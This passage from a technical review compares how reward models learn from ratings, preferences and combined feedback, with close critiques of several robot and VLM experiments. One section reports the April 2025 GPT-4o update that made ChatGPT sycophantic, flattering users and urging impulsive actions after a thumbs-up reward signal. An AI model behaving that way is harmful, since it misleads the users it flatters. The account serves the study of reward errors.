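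Uniform noise can still affect RbRL in a way the theorem does not cover, because the labels also set the class boundaries. For example, if there are 900 bad, 80 ok and 20 good segments and 30% of them get a random wrong label, the expected class sizes become 645, 194 and 161. If the predicted returns are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the boundaries move from 0.90 and 0.98 to about 0.65 and 0.84.

Balanced batches keep the boundaries in place, but they amplify the noise. Before balancing, 70% of the marks on truly bad segments are "bad" and 15% are "good". After balancing, the "bad" marks carry 39% of the weight on those segments, only slightly more than the 33% carried by the "good" marks.

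A network trained with MAE can also be slow to learn from hard examples. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score for the labelled class has size 1 − p for cross-entropy and 2p(1 − p) for MAE, where p is the probability the network gives that class. With 100 classes, p is about 0.01 before training, so the gradient is about 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.02 for MAE. Zhang and Sabuncu observed this slow learning on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A network trained with MAE reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven.

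This matters less for ratings, which usually have few classes. With three classes, an untrained network gives the correct one a probability of about 0.33, and the push at that probability is 0.67 for cross-entropy and 0.44 for MAE.

Zhang and Sabuncu propose a loss between the two:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the MAE. The weight on a label is p^(q−1). For p = 0.05 and q = 0.7, the weight is 2.5, compared with 20 for cross-entropy and 1 at q = 1. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes another common remedy, adding some cross-entropy to a robust loss that learns too slowly.

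MAE does not depend on how far apart two classes are. If the model gives "bad" a probability of 0.9 and the other two classes 0.05 each, the loss is 1.9 whether the teacher says "ok" or "good". In RbRL, distance still has an indirect effect through the class intervals, as it does with cross-entropy.

### What MAE added in the robot experiments

Luu and colleagues tested their changes to RbRL on three simulated robot-arm tasks: Sweep Into, Drawer Open and Soccer. They compared the full method with plain RbRL and two partial versions. One partial version kept the stratified sampling and class weights but used cross-entropy, and the other used MAE without balancing. They ran each method three times.

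Both changes contributed, and MAE gave the largest improvement over plain RbRL. Balancing helped most on Sweep Into and Drawer Open. Each measurement of a run's success rate used only ten episodes, so an average over three runs covers 30. At a true success rate of 50%, that average has a standard error of about nine percentage points from chance alone, before counting differences between the runs. The ablation is therefore good evidence only for large effects.

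It is less clear that resistance to noise explains the gain. With three classes, the published formula gives every mark a probability between about 16% and 58%. Within this range, cross-entropy weights the least expected mark at most 3.7 times as heavily as the most expected one, compared with 19 times in the earlier comparison. The two losses should therefore treat wrong labels fairly similarly. MAE may have helped for another reason, such as how it interacts with RbRL's moving boundaries, but the ablation did not test this.

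Luu and colleagues also tried MAE with comparisons, using it in the RL-VLM-F method, but it helped only slightly. They suggest that ambiguous pairs were a bigger problem there than wrong labels.

### Why label smoothing did not help

Label smoothing is an older remedy that keeps cross-entropy but makes the labels less certain. With three classes and a smoothing rate r, the program replaces the label by

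(1 − r) × label + r/3 for every class.

At r = 0.1, the rating the teacher chose gets a target of 0.933 and each of the others gets 0.033. Luu and colleagues found these softened targets ineffective when they used them in place of MAE on Drawer Open. They suggest that the share of wrong labels from a VLM is hard to estimate, especially with several classes.

The error rates support this explanation. A smoothing rate of 0.1 corresponds to an error rate of 6.7%, but about 35% of the VLM's Bad and Good ratings on this task were wrong, which would call for a smoothing rate of about 0.5. Smoothing also spreads the assumed errors evenly over the classes and treats every label as equally doubtful, so a failure rated Good still raises the learned reward.

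Smoothing has little effect on RbRL because RbRL's predictions are already nearly uniform. Smoothing mainly stops a model from becoming too certain, and RbRL never gives any rating a probability above 58%, which is far below the target of 93% with smoothing or 100% without it. If the current probability is 40%, the gap to the target is 53 points with smoothing and 60 without, so training changes the model in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same amount.

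### How many classes?

A finer scale can record more detail, but raters make more mistakes on it. If a teacher uses n marks equally often and errs uniformly at rate η, a mark carries

log₂ n − H(η) − η log₂(n − 1) bits

about the true class, where H(η) is again the entropy of a two-way choice. Two classes without errors carry 1 bit. Three classes carry more than that only if the error rate is below about 10%. At 20% they carry 0.66 bits, and four classes at 40% carry 0.40. Errors between adjacent classes cost less than this formula implies, because an adjacent mark still narrows down the quality.

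White and colleagues tested scales of two to eight classes with a human rater on the Cheetah running task. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers think that people can easily give a meaning to each class on a short scale but find it hard to use a very long one consistently. The rater was one of the researchers and each scale had only three runs, so the test is weak evidence for which number from three to seven is best.

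VLMs seem to need shorter scales. Luu and colleagues tried two, three and four classes. Two worked best on Sweep Into, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best on Drawer Open, where a drawer can be partly open. Four classes made performance worse on both tasks.

More classes can hurt even when the rater makes no mistakes. In another experiment by White and colleagues, a program rated segments from their true returns. More classes improved the results on the Walker task but made them worse on Quadruped, a four-legged robot. White and colleagues suspect that the class boundaries are the cause, because they had spaced them evenly over the range of possible returns. With even spacing, most segments can fall into one or two classes, so a finer scale may add classes that are almost empty.

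R4 seems less sensitive than RbRL to the number of rating classes. When Kharyal and colleagues varied that number on the Reacher task, RbRL's performance changed considerably and R4's stayed about the same. The ratings in this test also came from a program, so the result doesn't show whether a person could use the longer scales accurately.

Before training with VLM ratings, Luu and colleagues recommend having the VLM rate one successful trajectory several times on each candidate scale, then picking the scale whose ratings are most consistent and rise as the task progresses. On Drawer Open, this check favoured three classes, which also worked best in training.

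### What R4 learns from noisy ratings

R4 minimises the squared difference between a trajectory's predicted rank and its rating. Kharyal and colleagues analyse this loss when the rating c is noisy. If μ is the average rating that the teacher would give the trajectory over many attempts, the expected loss is

(rank − μ)² + variance of c.

The variance does not depend on the reward model, so the loss is lowest when the rank equals the average rating. R4 will therefore learn the right order even if individual ratings are often wrong, as long as better trajectories have higher average ratings. In practice each trajectory has only one rating, so R4 averages over the ratings of similar trajectories.

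Uniform noise changes the average rating of a trajectory whose true class is c to

μ = [1 − ηn/(n − 1)] × c + ηn/2.

The factor in front of c also appears in the proof for MAE, so under uniform noise R4's averages keep their order up to the same error rate of (n − 1)/n. The methods differ under other kinds of noise because R4 fits the average mark, while MAE, with a flexible enough model, picks the most common one. The table shows two invented cases.

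| Segment | Bad (0) | Ok (1) | Good (2) | Most common mark | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: closed drawer | 90% | 10% | 0% | Bad | 0.10 |
| Case 1: half-open drawer | 55% | 45% | 0% | Bad | 0.45 |
| Case 2: half-open drawer | 0% | 70% | 30% | Ok | 1.30 |
| Case 2: fully open drawer | 40% | 0% | 60% | Good | 1.20 |

In the first case, the teacher is strict about half-open drawers. Their average rating still differs from that of closed drawers, but their most common rating is the same. In the second case, the teacher sometimes rates a complete success as bad, much as Gemini did on Drawer Open. The most common ratings are right, but the averages reverse the order. R4 therefore handles errors between adjacent classes better, and MAE handles occasional gross errors better.

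The analysis leaves out how R4 draws one trajectory from each class, which it can only do using the noisy marks. With 900 truly bad, 80 truly ok and 20 truly good segments and 30% uniform noise, the average marks are 0.45, 1.00 and 1.55 respectively. R4's draws weight the three marks equally, which changes the averages to about 0.94, 1.15 and 1.77. The order stays the same, but the gap between bad and ok shrinks from 0.55 to about 0.20.

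Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 and RbRL with noisy ratings on the Inverted Double Pendulum, where the two methods reach similar final performance with clean ratings. They picked a share of the trajectories at random and moved each one's rating up or down by one class with equal probability. RbRL failed even at low noise levels, and R4 with 80% noise did about as well as RbRL with 10%.

The result is impressive, but this kind of noise suits R4 particularly well because moving ratings up and down equally often leaves the average unchanged for the middle classes. At 80% noise, only 20% of the ratings for these classes are correct and 40% fall in each neighbouring class, so a method that picks the most common rating would get them wrong. The test also used RbRL with its original cross-entropy loss, so it does not show whether R4 handles noise better than the MAE version of RbRL.

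### Asking again, or asking a better teacher

An experimenter can also reduce the noise before training by asking for each rating several times and taking the majority vote. Suppose a VLM chooses between "bad" and "good" and is right 65% of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority vote is right 72% of the time with three queries and 83% with nine. If it repeats the same errors on every query, accuracy stays at 65%.

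Nine queries could also go to nine different segments instead of one segment nine times. A reward model already averages over similar segments, so for a fixed budget, querying different segments often reduces random noise about as well and covers more behaviour. Repeated queries are more useful on a small sample of segments, to find out how much of the error is random.

Another option is to send only the doubtful cases to a better teacher. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, which does this for comparisons. A small, fast model scores how well each image matches a text description of the task, and prefers the segment with the higher total score. Doubtful comparisons go to a person or a large VLM.

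To find doubtful labels, the program checks how probable the small model's choice is according to the current reward model:

1. If the surprise, −log p, is below a lower threshold, the program accepts the label. The threshold adapts during training and is more lenient at the start.
2. If the surprise is above 6.9, meaning that the reward model gives the choice a probability below 0.001, the program assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
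3. Labels in between are uncertain. The better teacher judges some of them, up to a quarter of each new batch, and the program uses these answers to improve the small model as well.

On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED generally matched the PEBBLE method with 50% to 80% fewer answers from the better teacher. The reduction was largest for opening a drawer. When the better teacher was Gemini 1.5 Pro, ROVED did as well as RL-VLM-F or better with half as many of Gemini's answers.

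In an ablation, the researchers sent random pairs to the better teacher and left out the filtering. Performance fell but could still exceed PEBBLE's with the same number of answers, so part of the benefit comes from the many cheap labels. When the researchers stopped updating the small model, success rose at first and later dropped.

ROVED uses comparisons, and its rule would need changes to work with RbRL. In the three-class version of Luu and colleagues, every rating has a probability of at least about 16%, so the surprise never exceeds 1.9 and the program would never reverse a label. If a model with more confident predictions has been trained only on failures so far, as can happen early in training, the first correct "good" may look like an error, and reversing it would remove the most valuable label in the dataset.

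The filter also misses errors that the two models share. If the small model consistently favours some irrelevant feature and the reward model has learned to do the same, the two agree and the program accepts the label.

### Errors that no robust loss removes

Suppose a VLM usually rates a closed drawer "ok" instead of "bad" when there is a bright reflection on the handle. For those images, "ok" is both the most common rating and close to the average one, so a reward model trained with either MAE or R4 learns to reward the reflection. Neither loss can distinguish this error from a real preference, because the labels would be the same. If the agent can produce the reflection by moving the cabinet, it will do so more often, and an error that affected a few early segments may later affect most segments.

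When users tend to rate worse answers higher, collecting more of their ratings only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Suppose they give a thumbs up to 70% of accurate but blunt answers and 80% of flattering but less accurate ones. With 100 votes on each kind, the difference is 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. With 10,000, it is 16 standard errors, too large to be chance.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in effect a two-class scale. OpenAI thought the signal was often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes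 favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The thumbs ratings were only one possible cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may like a flattering answer when rating it and regret the advice later, so a sincere thumbs up can still be a poor measure of whether the answer helped.

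OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve the launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trial had much the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the launch.

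To detect a systematic error, an experimenter needs a measurement that does not share it. OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Removing a misleading feature in advance can also help. Luu and colleagues edited the robot out of their drawer images, so the arm's position could not influence the VLM's ratings.

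## Do agents learn better from ratings or from preferences?

In most direct tests so far, agents that learned from ratings did as well as or better than agents that learned from preferences. But the two groups usually also differed in the loss function, the method for choosing segments or the prompt, and any of these differences could explain part of the result.

### People as teachers

White and colleagues ran a user study in which the same people gave both ratings and preferences. The 20 participants had never worked with the simulated robots. Seven taught Cheetah, a two-legged runner, to run as fast as possible, seven taught a simulated swimmer, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips on a two-class scale and 30 minutes choosing between clips shown in pairs, in random order with a ten-minute break between the sessions. The clips were one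 to two seconds long. Training began during these sessions and continued for four million steps.

Agents trained on ratings did as well as agents trained on preferences, or better. On Cheetah the average rewards were close, partly because one participant's ratings produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while most others ended above 20. If the other six had all ended at 20, that one result would have lowered the average to about 16.

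White and colleagues suggest that some participants didn't understand the Cheetah task. They also report results for only the best three of the seven on each task, and among these, ratings clearly beat preferences. However, choosing the best results afterwards favours whichever method's results vary more. The best three of seven normally distributed results average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if two methods had the same mean but standard deviations of 10 and 20, this selection alone would put the more variable one about 8 points ahead.

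The explanation for the bad result is also doubtful. Every other Cheetah run ended with a positive reward, including the same person's run with preferences. That person may have understood the task only in the second session, or ratings may sometimes fail badly. The full results for all seven people are therefore the better evidence.

One of the researchers also taught Cheetah and the swimmer with both methods, and ratings worked better both times. These results come from a single run per method by someone who knew which method was new. The backflip had no reward function to measure success, so the researchers watched videos of the best agent from each method. Both could do a backflip, and the researchers thought the one that learned from ratings did it better.

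Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences, or about 421 ratings and 261 preferences over 30 minutes. Both kinds of judgement had two possible answers, so each could carry at most 1 bit, and the usual argument that a rating contains more information than a comparison doesn't apply to this study. Any advantage of ratings must come from their number or from what they measure.

These speeds seem to contradict the experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which workers finished the comparison version of each task sooner. But that version had half as many questions, and typing a number for each rating is harder than choosing between two marks. In the study by White and colleagues, people spent much of their time watching clips, and each preference required watching two.

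Measuring time per clip instead of per answer removes most of the conflict. Participants spent about 4.3 seconds per clip when rating and 3.4 seconds when comparing. The exception was Cheetah, where a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because participants often had to compare two very similar clips.

In the questionnaires, participants found giving preferences more demanding and discouraging than giving ratings, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

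### Simulated teachers

A program that knows the true reward can supply far more judgements than a person, and without mistakes. White and colleagues used such a program to compare RbRL with preference learning on two simulated robots, with 1,000 judgements for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. The program either chose the segment with the higher true return from a pair or rated a single segment by which of several equal ranges its return fell into. Both methods selected segments on which several reward models disagreed. The results are averages over ten runs, more than in most of these experiments.

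RbRL beat preference learning on the Walker robot only with five or six rating classes, and on the Quadruped robot only with two or three. An experimenter who used five classes for both might have reached a different conclusion. Preference learning has no comparable setting to tune, so picking the best number of classes after seeing the results gives ratings an advantage.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and three preference methods on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. The preference methods were PEBBLE; SURF, which uses data augmentation to learn more from each answer; and QPA, which collects preferences mainly on the agent's recent behaviour. A program again supplied the judgements, and each method had five runs. The table shows the average final return, measured by the environment's own reward.

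| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | RbRL | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 246 | 367 | 627 | 77 | 737 |
| Walker-stand | 154 | 293 | 215 | 239 | 594 |
| Cheetah-run | 464 | 496 | 502 | 111 | 748 |
| Quadruped-walk | 107 | 142 | 59 | 438 | 501 |
| Quadruped-run | 215 | 120 | 63 | 467 | 451 |
| Humanoid-stand | 30 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 537 |

R4 had a higher average than every preference method on every task. RbRL, which also learns from ratings, was far behind the preference methods on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run but far ahead of them on both Quadruped tasks. On Walker-walk, R4 beat RbRL by 660 points and the best preference method by 110. How a method uses its labels can therefore matter more than whether they are ratings or preferences.

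Kharyal and colleagues report that R4's final return was significantly higher than that of all four other methods on four of the six tasks, using a threshold of 0.0125 to allow for four comparisons per task. But the p-values look too small for five runs. On Walker-walk, R4's mean return was 737 (standard deviation 173) and QPA's was 627 (standard deviation 199). With five independent results per method, that difference would have a p-value of about 0.4. The reported value is 0.005, which is what 50 results per method would give. The test may have counted several episodes from each run as independent, although they come from the same agent and the same learned reward.

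The p-values for learning speed, measured by the area under the learning curve, do fit five runs. R4 had the better average in all 18 comparisons with preference methods, but only 10 of the differences pass the threshold. Kharyal and colleagues write that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks, but their figures support this only for Humanoid-stand. On Quadruped-run, R4 learned significantly faster than the three preference methods, but not significantly faster than RbRL.

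The simulated teacher also made ratings unusually informative. It started with 13 to 17 rating classes, depending on the task, so a rating could carry up to about 4 bits of information. On Walker-walk, it could distinguish a return of 15 from one of 25, on a scale that goes up to 1,000. The people who rated clips for R4 used fewer classes and applied them less consistently.

R4 also had its own rules for when to ask for judgements and which segments to choose. Kharyal and colleagues tried R4's schedule with the preference methods, which performed the same or worse, so the table shows those methods with their usual settings. This makes it less likely that R4 did better only because of its schedule.

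### A VLM as the teacher

In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced RL-VLM-F, which learns from preferences, and found that its agents did better than agents trained on ratings. The rating method asked the VLM for a raw score between 0 and 1 for each image and trained a reward model to predict that score.

This result doesn't rule out ratings in general. The VLM had to choose from many possible scores between 0 and 1, and the prompt defined only the highest, a perfectly achieved goal. In RL-VLM-F, the VLM also described and compared the images before it answered, while in the baseline it was prompted for a score directly. Ratings might have worked better if the VLM had first described the image and then chosen from a few named classes.

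RL-VLM-F discards the pairs that the VLM labels −1, which keeps made-up preferences out of the reward model's training data but wastes queries. If a VLM gave this label to 30% of 10,000 pairs, the reward model would train on only 7,000. Luu and colleagues count this waste as a disadvantage of preferences. However, a preference method doesn't have to discard ties, because the Bradley–Terry loss can use them. But the −1 label doesn't distinguish real ties from pairs the VLM could not judge.

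Luu and colleagues kept the two steps of an analysis followed by an answer in their method, ERL-VLM, but made the answer a rating instead of a comparison. They found that the quality of the ratings depended heavily on the analysis.

Single images were enough for the robot-arm tasks but not for the kitchen tasks, which come from ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent follows written instructions. For the kitchen tasks, the first prompt gives the VLM a series of images with the action taken between consecutive images, and the VLM describes what changed at each step. In response to the second prompt, it rates each step Bad, Average or Good. Average covers partial completion and any step the VLM identifies as critical, such as one that brings the target object into view.

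Luu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both ratings and preferences, with randomly chosen segments, the same number of queries and the same reinforcement learning settings. They allowed 10,000 queries for each of three robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and 1,500 in total for 20 ALFRED tasks, grouped into four types. They also tested two methods that measure how well images or videos match a text description. They ran each method three times.

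ERL-VLM outperformed all the other methods in six of the seven task groups and was about equal to RL-VLM-F in the other, Drawer Open. It was ahead of RL-VLM-F on Sweep Into and Soccer, and the gap was largest in ALFRED, where RL-VLM-F barely learned anything. Agents trained on ratings also outperformed agents trained on ALFRED's own reward at picking up and placing objects. ALFRED gives its reward only for success, while ratings can also reward the agent for finding the object.

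The Soccer result is less certain than the others. When Luu and colleagues ran the original RL-VLM-F code, it came close to its published results on Sweep Into and Drawer Open but did worse than published on Soccer. Part of the lead on Soccer may therefore come from a weak run of RL-VLM-F.

ERL-VLM was also tested on a real robot arm, using 50 human demonstrations per task. The agent trained with ERL-VLM opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for an agent rewarded only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for one that imitated the demonstrations directly. This shows that VLM ratings can be useful outside a simulator. The test didn't include a preference method, so it doesn't show whether ratings are better than preferences.

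### When are two budgets equal?

Most of these experiments give each method the same number of queries, but a preference query shows two segments and a rating query shows one, so a person has to assess twice as many trajectories for preferences, as Kharyal and colleagues point out. The table shows what the teacher saw and how many labels the reward model received in four of the tests. The ALFRED figures assume ten ratings per answer because the published examples have between 7 and 15.

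| Test | Ratings: segments seen | Ratings: labels | Preferences: segments seen | Preferences: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User study, 30 minutes | 421 | 421 | 522 | 261 |
| Simulated Walker | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| One MetaWorld task | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | up to 10,000 |
| One ALFRED task (average) | 75 | about 750 | 150 | up to 75 |

In the robot-arm tasks, using the same number of queries for both methods gives preferences an advantage, because each comparison uses twice as many images as a rating. If the experimenter paid per image, 10,000 ratings would cost as much as 5,000 comparisons. So if ratings win with equal numbers of queries, they would probably win by more with equal budgets.

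In ALFRED, comparing ratings and preferences on the same number of queries favours ratings, because a rating query returns a label for every step, while a preference query returns one label for two whole segments. Although nine of the eleven marks for the attempt to pick up a tomato are Bad, together the marks could carry up to 9.5 bits by the entropy formula, while a preference carries at most 1. The marks also show which step mattered, which a preference does not.

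Luu and colleagues attribute RL-VLM-F's failure in ALFRED to having few preferences, about 75 per task, and to how little information each one conveys. That is plausible, but the rating method's advantage comes from asking about every step as well as from using ratings. A program could also ask a VLM which steps brought the agent closer to the goal, or ask it for a single rating of a whole segment. Without tests of these alternatives, it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to using ratings rather than preferences.

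The prompts were also worded differently. The ALFRED rating prompt told the VLM to give partial credit when the target came into view, while the preference prompt only asked which segment achieved the goal better, so only the rating prompt described progress short of completing the task. On Sweep Into, the wording may instead have helped preferences. The preference prompt described the goal as minimising the distance between the cube and the hole, which makes it easy to rank two failures, while the rating prompt described a cube lying on the hole.

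To separate these causes, an experimenter could collect ratings, convert them into pairwise preferences and train one reward model on each, so that both models learn from the same answers but with different losses. If agents trained with the two models did equally well, the advantage of ratings would lie mostly in how little labeling they need to produce a ranking. If the agent trained with the ratings model did better, the cause would be either the rating levels or the rating loss. A separate set of direct preferences, collected with the same amount of labeling, would then show whether the VLM judges pairs more accurately.

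Time is the fairest budget for human judgements, and the user study by White and colleagues used it. For a VLM, the cost of processing images and text is a more useful budget than the number of queries. Neither budget includes running the agent, which on a real robot can take more time or money than collecting the judgements. An experimenter with plenty of judgements but a slow robot would care more about how many attempts the agent needs.

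### Results with newer models

Preference methods have done better in some later tests than in those by Luu and colleagues. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran RL-VLM-F with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it reached a 100% success rate on Soccer, Sweep Into and Drawer Open. Since ERL-VLM's lead in MetaWorld came from the first two of these tasks, it may not show that ratings are better in general.

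The 100% comes from the best checkpoint of each of three runs, with five test episodes per checkpoint. An agent that succeeds only 85% of the time could quite possibly succeed in all fifteen episodes, and choosing the best checkpoint hides any later decline. Luu and colleagues instead plotted success throughout training. The newer result shows that agents can learn all three tasks from preferences, but not that they learn as quickly or as steadily as they do from ratings.

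A more accurate teacher may explain part of the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested models on 100 pairs of images per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right image 87% of the time for Soccer, 87% for Sweep Into and 84% for Drawer Open, while GPT-4.1-nano scored 60%, 81% and 65%, respectively. Chen and colleagues did not test Gemini 1.5 Pro, so how much the newer model contributed is unknown.

RL-VLM-F was much less successful in Minecraft, an open-world video game. With the same VLM, it succeeded in 53% of attempts to fight a spider, 50% to milk a cow, 47% to shear a sheep and 29% to hunt a cow. Chen and colleagues raised these figures to 85%, 95%, 70% and 52% while still using only preferences. They trained a second model on the same preferences to compare the current image with one from 16 steps earlier. This model gives a reward of 1 for progress, −1 for lost progress and 0 when it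 isn't confident, and the agent receives the average of this and the ordinary reward.

The paper calls the ordinary reward absolute because it scores one state at a time, but that reward is also learned from preferences, so the experiment doesn't compare preferences with ratings. It does reveal a problem that both can have. Suppose an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No position is better than all the others, so a reward for single positions can't teach the task, whether it comes from preferences or from ratings of still images. A teacher that sees a clip of the movement could rate it correctly, but the reward model would also need to take the movement as input.

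*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tested RL-VLM-F with a newer VLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, and far fewer pairs, 728 per run. The agents trained for 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as Luu and colleagues used. The table shows the average success rate and standard error over five runs, each tested on 20 episodes. The second method in the table asks the VLM for a preference without asking for an analysis first.

| Reward | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
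|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | 92% ± 5 | 39% ± 16 | 28% ± 12 |
| Preferences without analysis | 89% ± 5 | 39% ± 21 | 38% ± 16 |
| Benchmark's own reward | 86% ± 10 | 100% ± 0 | 88% ± 8 |

On Drawer Open, 728 preferences were enough to match the benchmark's reward. Ten thousand queries may be far more than a current VLM needs for this task, and a comparison at that budget could hide a difference in how many answers the two methods need. On the other two tasks, preferences did much worse than the benchmark's reward, even though a closed door is easy to recognise. The experiment did not include ratings, so it can't show whether they would have matched the benchmark's reward there.

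Analysing the images first made no clear difference, although it doubled the number of calls to the VLM. Luu and colleagues found the analysis important for ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models may need the analysis less, or it may matter less when the VLM sees both images. If it still matters for ratings, each rating needs two calls while a direct preference needs one, and ratings lose much of their cost advantage.

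VLMeg, the method in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), asks a VLM for at most one yes or no per episode. This amounts to a two-class rating and avoids fine-grained ratings or preferences. The paper argues that VLMs are better at answering whether a task is complete than at predicting exact rewards. To avoid pointless queries, VLMeg skips episodes in which no image resembles a successful outcome. In the other episodes, the VLM judges the image that most resembles one.

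VLMeg outperformed five other VLM-based rewards, including Robometer, on 12 MetaWorld tasks and three tasks with a real robot arm. The five included both absolute rewards, which score whole trajectories, and relative ones, which estimate the progress between two frames. But VLMeg combines its yes-or-no answers with a reward at every step for following a generated video of a successful attempt. The answers alone would rarely reward an untrained agent, and the comparison doesn't show how much they contributed.

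The VLM's accuracy also depended on having reference images for comparison. On a tap-closing task, it judged success correctly 100% of the time with them and 42% of the time without them. Even with a clear view of the tap, it recognised only 20% of successes when the robot arm's position was very different from that in the expert's video, compared with 100% when the positions were similar. A reference image gives an absolute judgement some of the benefit of a comparison, but it can also make the VLM reject a completed task because an irrelevant detail looks different.

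## Can ratings and comparisons be used together?

A reward model can learn from ratings and comparisons together, and in several tests this worked better than using only one of them. Ratings indicate how good a segment is in absolute terms, which comparisons don't, and comparisons can rank segments that have the same rating. But the method of combining them matters. In one robot experiment, a policy trained on the sum of a comparison reward and two absolute rewards did worse than policies trained on any one of the three.

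### Comparisons with a strength

The simplest combination is to ask which segment is better and by how much. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot trajectories with a slider between them. They model the slider's position as

ψ = [R(A) − R(B)] / β, limited to the range from −1 to 1,

where β is the reward gap at which a person pushes the slider all the way to one end. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height, so the robot only has to learn the weights. A plain choice of A excludes every set of weights that gives B the higher return. A slider position between the two ends, if it is free of noise, also fixes the size of the difference as a multiple of β, which excludes far more.

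However, β differs from person to person. If A is better by 0.3, a person with a β of 0.6 puts the slider at 0.5, and a person with a β of 0.3 pushes it to the end. The slider therefore brings back part of the calibration problem that comparisons avoid. Scoring every option higher by the same amount still has no effect, because only the difference between options matters, but people can still report the same difference with different slider positions. Wilde and colleagues estimate β for each person along with the weights.

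The first tests of the slider used simulated users in a driving task with ten features. After 20 well-chosen queries, the cosine similarity between learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a plain choice that allowed ties. The driving differed less, earning 100% of the best possible reward with the slider and 97% with the plain choice. These simulations used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but pilot trials with real people suggested 0.35, so the simulations may overstate the slider's advantage.

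In two studies with 18 and 14 people, participants taught a robot how to serve a drink, with ten queries per method. The rewards learned from the slider were better at predicting further slider answers, but this test favours the slider. Participants did not rate the resulting trajectories significantly differently, and they found the plain choice slightly easier.

For language models, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats the strength of a preference as a probability. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss but lets the label for A, z, be any number from 0 to 1 instead of only 0, 0.5 or 1. With five levels, z might be 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals z, so for a label of 0.8 the target reward gap is about 1.39. Close pairs don't have to be discarded. By contrast, Liu, Pan and colleagues report that the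 Llama team collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

Their theory assumes only that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Finer labels then give the same average loss with less random variation. If 80% of people prefer A, a label that has to be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. If 0.5 is also allowed, the label can be 1 for 60% of the time and 0.5 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.06. If 0.8 is allowed, every label can be 0.8, so the variance can be zero. They prove that any such scale is at least as good as two-way labels on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model can fit random noise and is used to bound how much worse it does on new data.

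In the experiment, a small Llama model's accuracy on a benchmark unlike the training data rose from 76.7% with two levels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A small Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.4% with two levels to 85.8% with three and stayed there with five. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the third level, which allows ties. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

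A larger reward model produced all these labels in a way that satisfied the assumption, so the experiment does not test whether people's labels satisfy it, and there is reason to doubt that they do. If one drawer is open by 10 cm and another by 12 cm, everyone may agree that the second is better, but only slightly. The label should then be 1 if it measures the share of people who prefer the second drawer, but nearer 0.8 if it measures how strongly they prefer it. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite meaning but requires annotators to guess other people's opinions.

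They also varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy on the unfamiliar benchmark rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma and hardly changed for Llama. When every pair was a tie, both models failed, because a reward model that gives everything the same score fits such data perfectly. An agent that has only failed so far could easily produce such a dataset.

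Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tried two other ways to use the strength. Annotators judged one of two language-model answers to be slightly better, better or much better, which sets m to 1, 2 or 3. If d is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other, the losses are

margin loss = −log σ(d − m) and scaled loss = −m log σ(d),

where σ is the logistic function. With the margin loss, a "much better" pair keeps pushing until the gap is well above 3, an amount that the experimenter has chosen. The scaled loss has the same effect as including that pair three times. It makes the model give priority to clear preferences but sets no target for the gap. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5 and the scaled loss reached 92.7. The follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), kept the scaled loss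 for its conventional reward models.

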